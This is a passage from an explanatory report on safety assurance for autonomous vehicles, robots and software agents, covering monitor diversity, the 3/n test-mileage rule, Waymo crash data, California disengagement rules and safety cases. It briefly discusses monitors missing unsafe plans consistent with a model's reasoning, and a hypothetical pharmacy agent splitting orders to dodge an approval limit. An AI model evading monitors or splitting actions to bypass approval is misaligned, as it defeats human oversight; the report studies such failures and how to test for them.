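A sceptic can object that a monitor is likely to miss whatever the monitored system misses, most plausibly when both use the same network. When Dario and colleagues added heavy noise to their runway pictures, the network made mistakes on 81.6% of them. The monitor of the network's internal values caught only about 6% of those mistakes. The monitor that measured the pictures caught all of them, but it rejected every picture. Similarly, some of the unsafe paths in *Drive the Thoughts* matched the model's written reasoning, so a consistency check could not detect them.

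NHTSA is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to watch the road. FSD has software to detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance, and NHTSA suspects that this software fails to detect the problem and warn the driver. The agency's summary lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues* says the investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent in July, still calls the failure "potential" and asks Tesla for more data. If the software judges visibility from the same camera images that FSD uses to drive, fog could impair both the driving and the visibility check.

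Adding a monitor helps only if it catches dangerous situations that the others miss. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) argues that the benefit of diverse components depends on how strongly their failures are correlated. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of dangerous situations. If their misses are independent, 0.25% of situations get past both. If the second monitor misses half of what the first misses, 2.5% do, which is ten times as many.

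*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a related distinction about monitors in finance. Staggering their readings shortens the gaps between readings but doesn't remove a bias that all the monitors share.

This is the argument for a simple monitor with its own sensor, such as an ultrasonic sensor with a fixed braking rule. The rule shares no training data with the camera network, and engineers can test it thoroughly because it does so little. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly places a safety layer beside a learned driving system. To test the safety layer, the researchers record the driving system's actions on an empty road and replay them with obstacles present, as if the system had failed to detect them. They expected an earlier version of the design to prevent collisions but sometimes brake too cautiously.

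Simple monitors can miss danger too. Cheng and colleagues also tested two fixed rules, one based on the time left before a collision and the other on safe distances between vehicles. On the highway, neither rule flagged any dangerous frames at the chosen thresholds. At the junction, the time-based rule caught 35% of dangerous frames at the loose threshold. In *Drive the Thoughts*, a rule-based monitor took about two milliseconds per check but had the lowest F-score, 0.38. Monitors that used a language model as a judge scored higher, but those that wrote out their reasoning were too slow to check every plan.

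A collision monitor also can't detect whether the machine is doing the right job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) injects commands that are safe at the time but put the vehicle where it can no longer complete its mission. The delivery robot would pass every collision check while taking the insulin to the closed ward. To detect that error, its monitor would need an up-to-date list of open wards, which the robot's cameras and scanners can't supply.

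## Which practices cover which category, and how much evidence they need

Engineers usually developed each preventive or corrective practice for one kind of trouble, and a practice that works well for a burnt-out motor controller may do nothing about a glass door. The table matches practices to categories, using the hospital's robots and its pharmacy agent as examples. The last column gives the rate worth measuring in each case.

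| Category | Prevent | Detect | Correct | Useful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (controller burns out) | FMEA, ISO 26262, redundant parts | Watchdog, residuals | Switch to a spare or stop safely, then repair | Failures per operating hour |
| Malfunction (scanner drops out) | FMEA, sensors of different designs | Residuals added up over time, recordings | Retry, filter or vote, then find the cause through FRACAS | Dropouts per hour, and time lost |
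| Dysfunction (one robot misses its dock) | Production checks, maintenance | Comparison with the fleet | Recalibrate, reset or replace that robot | Misses per attempt, for each robot |
| Misfunction (motor disturbs a heart monitor) | Search for side effects during design | Complaints from users | Repair one unit, or redesign the type if all of them do it | Complaints per robot in service |
| Functional insufficiency (no robot sees glass) | ISO 21448, STPA | Independent sensor, monitoring after release | Restrict the operating conditions, then change the design | Collisions per closed glass door met |
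| Conduct failure (agent splits an order) | Minimal permissions, approval outside the agent | Review of whole sequences of actions | Undo the action, narrow the permissions | Violations per action |

Fault injection is missing from the table because it tests the other practices.

A hospital cannot determine from this how much testing is enough. Rare and serious events often require more testing than anyone can do before the machine goes into service.

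### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has covered n miles without a death. Its true death rate is probably not zero, since a fleet with a low rate could easily get that far. If the rate is λ deaths per mile and stays constant, the chance of no deaths in n miles is exp(−λn), the formula that earlier gave the robot's reliability. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which so clean a record would occur only 5% of the time:

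exp(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

The rule works for anything one can count. If the delivery robot has made 30,000 trips without a collision, the upper limit on its collision rate is 3/30,000, or one collision per 10,000 trips.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this calculation to driverless cars. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. 3/n falls to that rate when n is about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

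Even 275 million miles is a lower bound, because it assumes that nobody dies. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so it would pass the test only 5% of the time, as intended. A fleet twice as safe would average 1.5 deaths. Its chance of having none is exp(−1.5), or 22%, so it would usually have to keep driving to pass. The same reasoning gives the distance it would need after one or more deaths.

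| Deaths so far | 95% upper limit on the rate | Miles needed to show at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 578 million |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 965 million |

Stronger claims take far more driving. Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If a fleet really is 20% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock estimate that it would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a difference. For a fleet that is 5% safer, they estimate 215 billion miles.

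*Driving to Safety* uses a Gaussian approximation for these larger figures. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this approximation is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes limits for zero to ten fatal crashes instead. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula, but it matters for fleets that are much safer than people. For a fleet that is 90% safer, the simplest version of Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 31 million miles. But driving that far without a death only supports an upper limit of about 10 deaths per 100 million miles, nine times the human rate. Kalra and Paddock recommend the approximation only where they expect more than 30 failures, and the expected number for this fleet over 31 million miles is 0.03.

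### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the company added 50 million of those miles in the last three months, so it must have passed 275 million in July.

That doesn't mean Waymo has passed the test, because at least one person has died in a crash involving one of its cars. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona news report, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. The upper limit at the end of June was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles if this death doesn't count, and 1.75 (4.74/271.3 million) if it does, which is well above the human rate.

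The human death rate includes deaths regardless of blame, so leaving this one out would bias the comparison in Waymo's favour, even though few engineers would call being hit from behind a failure of the car in front. Attributing the whole death to Waymo biases the comparison against it, because the national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, and this crash involved three. The national figure also covers rural highways and every kind of vehicle, while Clubic says that Waymo's own comparison uses only city streets. Clubic adds that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

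For more common events, the record is long enough to be informative. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a fleet needs about 161 million miles to show that it causes 20% fewer injuries than human drivers, and Waymo claims a much larger reduction, 82% fewer crashes with injuries. The weak point is the human benchmark, because drivers don't report every minor crash to the police. Waymo therefore applies a 32% correction to the human figure for injury crashes. Without it, the reduction would still be about three-quarters.

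The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, has made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over about 50 million Waymo miles. That is roughly 64 crashes, enough to put Waymo's rate between 1.0 and 1.6 if the crashes were independent, so chance can't explain the gap. The results differ between cities, however. Clubic reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

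A crash rate also depends on what counts as a crash. Under a federal order, Waymo must report any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) gives 797 such reports in six months. At 50 million miles a quarter, that would be about eight per million miles, six times the rate in the IIHS study. Much of the difference probably comes from the definition, as it did for the underwater vehicle Sentry.

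Infobae also reports two reservations about such figures. David Harkey, president of the IIHS, says current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall safety figures can be used as public relations to play down unusual cases and minor incidents.

### What a software update does to old evidence

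The 3/n rule assumes that the machine stays the same throughout the n miles, but Waymo drove its 271 million miles on many software releases. If the fleet replaced its software every six weeks, it would drive about 23 million miles on each release at its spring 2026 pace. If nobody died in those miles, the data from that release alone would put the upper limit at 13 deaths per 100 million miles, about 12 times the human rate.

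Adding up the miles from every release gives a much better figure, but it can make a bad release hard to detect. Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, the last 25 million of them on new software that kills five people per 100 million miles. That is more than four times the human rate, but the software would still have a 29% chance, exp(−1.25), of causing no deaths in those 25 million miles.

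Discarding all the old evidence after every update would be too strict. Pan and colleagues recommend that engineers document each change and retest whatever it affects, since earlier results for those parts may no longer be valid. If an update changes only the robot's display, the brake tests remain valid. The difficulty is knowing what an update affects. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, and an engineer listing the behaviour to retest might well have left out how the cars respond to stopped school buses. When a maker retrains a neural network, there may be no behaviour that engineers can clearly leave out of the retest.

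An update can also be a repair, and the mileage needed to test a repair is easier to reach. Pan and colleagues treat each change as a repair and compare the rate of failures before and after it. If a fault caused one incident per million miles, three million miles without such an incident after the repair are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate has fallen. Waymo drives that far in less than a week. But the new miles have to include the circumstances that caused the incidents. For example, three million miles driven in July, when most schools are closed, would provide very little evidence that a fault involving school buses had been repaired.

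### Disengagements on California roads

Because deaths and serious injuries are rare, people have looked for a more frequent event that might stand in for them. For years, the usual choice in California was the disengagement, when a test car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019 to see whether four companies' cars were improving.

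Their model assumes that the expected number of disengagements in a month is

miles driven × exp(α + βt)

where t is the month, α sets the company's starting level and β is its monthly trend. A negative β means fewer disengagements per mile as time passes.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly trend (β) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 |
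| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest disengagement rate, because it drove by far the most. Ranking the companies by the raw count would have put it last.

Waymo's β of −0.021 corresponds to about 2% fewer disengagements per mile each month, or 38% fewer by the end of the period. Judging whether this is more than chance requires the standard error, which describes how much the estimate would typically vary. The simplest model, Poisson, assumes that the standard deviation of a monthly count is the square root of the expected count, so a month with nine expected events has a standard deviation of three. This model gives a standard error of 0.011, which puts the trend nearly two standard errors below zero. That looks like weak evidence of improvement.

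But the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what a Poisson model predicts. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied the standard error by √2.03, which gives 0.016. The 95% interval for β then runs from about −0.052 to +0.010. Over the whole period, that is anything from a 70% fall to a 27% rise, so the data don't establish whether Waymo's cars improved. They do still establish an improvement for Cruise and Pony AI after the same correction.

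The correction doesn't identify the cause of the extra variation. Pan and colleagues suggest that bad months may have clustered, or that the companies changed their fleets or routes. A company that moved its cars from the suburbs to the city centre could have more disengagements per mile even if its software had improved.

Disengagement counts are an imperfect measure of failures. A careful test driver may take over because a cyclist ahead looks unsteady, even though the car would have coped, and a car may run a red light without a disengagement because its driver is looking elsewhere. The count therefore depends on the drivers and their instructions as well as on the car, and a company could lower it by telling drivers to wait longer before they intervene. Pan and colleagues also warn against adding disengagements and collisions together, since collisions are much rarer and more severe.

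California has since dropped the measure. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the state's new driverless vehicle rules says that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report when a test driver takes over because of a system failure, which the DMV defines as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably performing its part of the driving. The state adopted the rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says that companies will also have to report immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled.

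The new measure is an improvement because it excludes the cases of the careful driver and the unsteady cyclist, but it may also exclude functional insufficiencies. For example, a test driver might grab the wheel because the car is heading between cones into a closed lane, even though every part is working as designed. One company could argue that it had nothing to report because nothing malfunctioned or degraded. Another might report the same kind of event because the car could not perform the driving task reliably. The two companies' figures would then be hard to compare.

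### Safety cases

Waymo says it uses a safety case to evaluate whether its cars are ready. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo describes its mileage figures as retrospective validation and does not rely on them to decide readiness.

A safety case for the delivery robot might start with the claim that the robot is acceptably safe in the corridors of one named hospital. Three narrower claims could support it: the robot stops for any obstacle in its path, it stops safely if its scanner fails, and staff can always halt it by hand. Each needs evidence, such as test results for the first and fault injection for the second. The case must also list its assumptions, for instance that the robot's routes have no glass doors. If the hospital later installs one, someone can look up which claim depended on that assumption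 and what to test again.

Pan and colleagues recommend that engineers write a similar document, a reliability case, before they give any AI system more autonomy. It covers the intended function, the operating conditions, the definition of failure, the metrics, the test data, the monitoring, and the limits of the evidence. In the one they filled in for the California data, they specify that a disengagement is not a crash.

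California now requires companies that want a permit to describe their safety case. The DMV accepts that no single safety standard covers automated driving, so a company may choose its standards and methods, but it must explain them and how its evidence supports the case. It does not have to submit all the evidence, which the DMV says may be highly technical and voluminous. This is practical, but a regulator reading the application will see the argument more clearly than the test results behind it. The DMV also removed the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case, because companies have to keep revising the case for as long as they use the system.

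Three documents give more detailed guidance on what such an argument needs.

- **UL 4600** comes from the American safety organisation UL, which first published it in 2020 and issued a third edition in 2023. It covers autonomous products, including driverless cars. It sets no required number of test miles. Instead, it lists topics that the safety case has to address and requires an independent assessment. It also requires indicators that show, once the product is in service, whether the claims in the case still hold.
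- **AMLAS** is a method for machine-learning components that researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a part of the argument. For a network that detects glass doors, the team would have to justify both the required detection rate and the claim that its pictures represent the hospital's doors.
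- **IEEE 7009**, a 2024 standard from the engineering association IEEE, concerns fail-safe design for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, including how to measure and test a system's ability to fail safely.

IEEE 7009 is most useful for failures and malfunctions, where the machine has something to react to. AMLAS deals with one important source of functional insufficiencies, but only inside the learned component. A team could follow every stage of AMLAS for a network that recognises people and still produce a robot that hits glass doors, if the robot's specification never mentioned glass. UL 4600 is broad enough to cover all of these problems, but the result depends on how well the team answers the questions in it.

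### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

It is hard to get good evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people. But the government also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, and operators changed their equipment and procedures, so any later fall in accidents can't be attributed to safety cases alone. Comparing companies is difficult too, because those that write good safety cases are probably also careful in other ways.

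Leveson, who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases for inviting confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to argue that a robot is safe will look for successful tests. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the robot is unsafe, as an STPA team does when it starts from a list of losses.

The best-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft type had a recent safety case. In his official review, published in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades.

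This example shows that the bias Leveson describes can affect a real safety case. It isn't enough to conclude that safety cases do more harm than good, and the review recommended improving them rather than abolishing them. Independent reviewers can help if they have the time and authority to look for counterevidence. For the delivery robot, a reviewer might walk the routes and look for anything a laser would pass through before reading the safety case.

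### Failure rates and design shortcomings

The Nimrod's long record of successful flights had encouraged people to trust a weak argument. Critics of software failure rates, such as Khlaaf and Leveson, fear something similar. But Pan and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to reliable AI is a lack of field measurements, not the lack of another classification. They say that without measured rates, nobody can tell whether a repair has improved anything.

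The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Khlaaf objects to treating software like a part that wears out, but she does not reject probabilities altogether. Her example of a risk assessment rates biased output from a language model as "occasional", with a likelihood between one in 1,000 and one in 10. Kalra and Paddock, who supplied the best-known figures on test mileage, conclude that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety, and recommend simulation, accelerated testing and pilot studies as well.

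The two sides disagree about whether a rate measured in one place will hold in another. Suppose the robot has made 100,000 trips without a collision in a hospital that has no glass doors. The upper limit on its collision rate is 3 per 100,000 trips, which is correct for that robot in that building. The robot then moves to a hospital where it meets a closed glass door on one trip in 20, and it hits about 5,000 doors in the next 100,000 trips.

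An engineer can separate the two by adding up the risk over the conditions the robot meets:

collisions per trip = sum over all conditions of (share of trips with the condition × chance of a collision in that condition)

The first factor depends on the hospital and the second on the robot. Suppose the maker adds an ultrasonic sensor and sends the robot towards closed glass doors 3,000 times without a collision. The upper limit on the collision rate is then one per 1,000 doors, which in the second hospital means one per 20,000 trips. Ordinary deliveries would have taken 60,000 trips to establish the same limit. A hospital with more glass can calculate its own limit from the share of its trips that meet a closed glass door.

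This is a simple form of accelerated testing. Pan and colleagues describe other ways to collect evidence faster, such as running more tasks in the same time or feeding the system deliberately corrupted data. With software, repeated trials in any of these methods can add little evidence. If the robot approaches one door 3,000 times in the same light and from the same angle, it may do exactly the same thing every time, and the maker would learn little more than from the first approach. The 3/n rule applies only if the 3,000 approaches vary as much as those in service will.

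The sum includes only conditions somebody has thought of, which is the best argument for also measuring the overall rate in service. If nobody thought of mirrored walls, collisions with them will still count toward the measured total. If that total is higher than the sum, the engineers know that something is missing from their list, though they will have to investigate to find out what.

Gorman and Payne (2019), in *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment*, use the example of uncrewed ships to raise another problem with failure rates. The usual analysis treats the likelihood and severity of a failure as separate. But an autonomous ship can detect and respond to trouble, so the severity depends partly on how it responds. Gorman and Payne would therefore also measure how much of its capability the ship keeps and how fast it recovers. For example, two delivery robots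 might each have a scanner fail once a month. One stops for ten hours, while the other drives at half speed for two. Their failure rates are the same, but the first loses ten hours of work a month and the second loses the equivalent of one.

Tests of software agents need the same care over what to count. If the pharmacy agent places 1,000 orders without exceeding its authority, the upper limit on its violation rate is three per 1,000 orders. At 50 orders a day, that allows about one violation a week. And if none of those orders came near the £1,000 limit, the agent never had a reason to split one. A better test would give it several hundred varied orders that it could complete only by asking for approval or by breaking the rules, and count how often it asked. The pharmacy would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.
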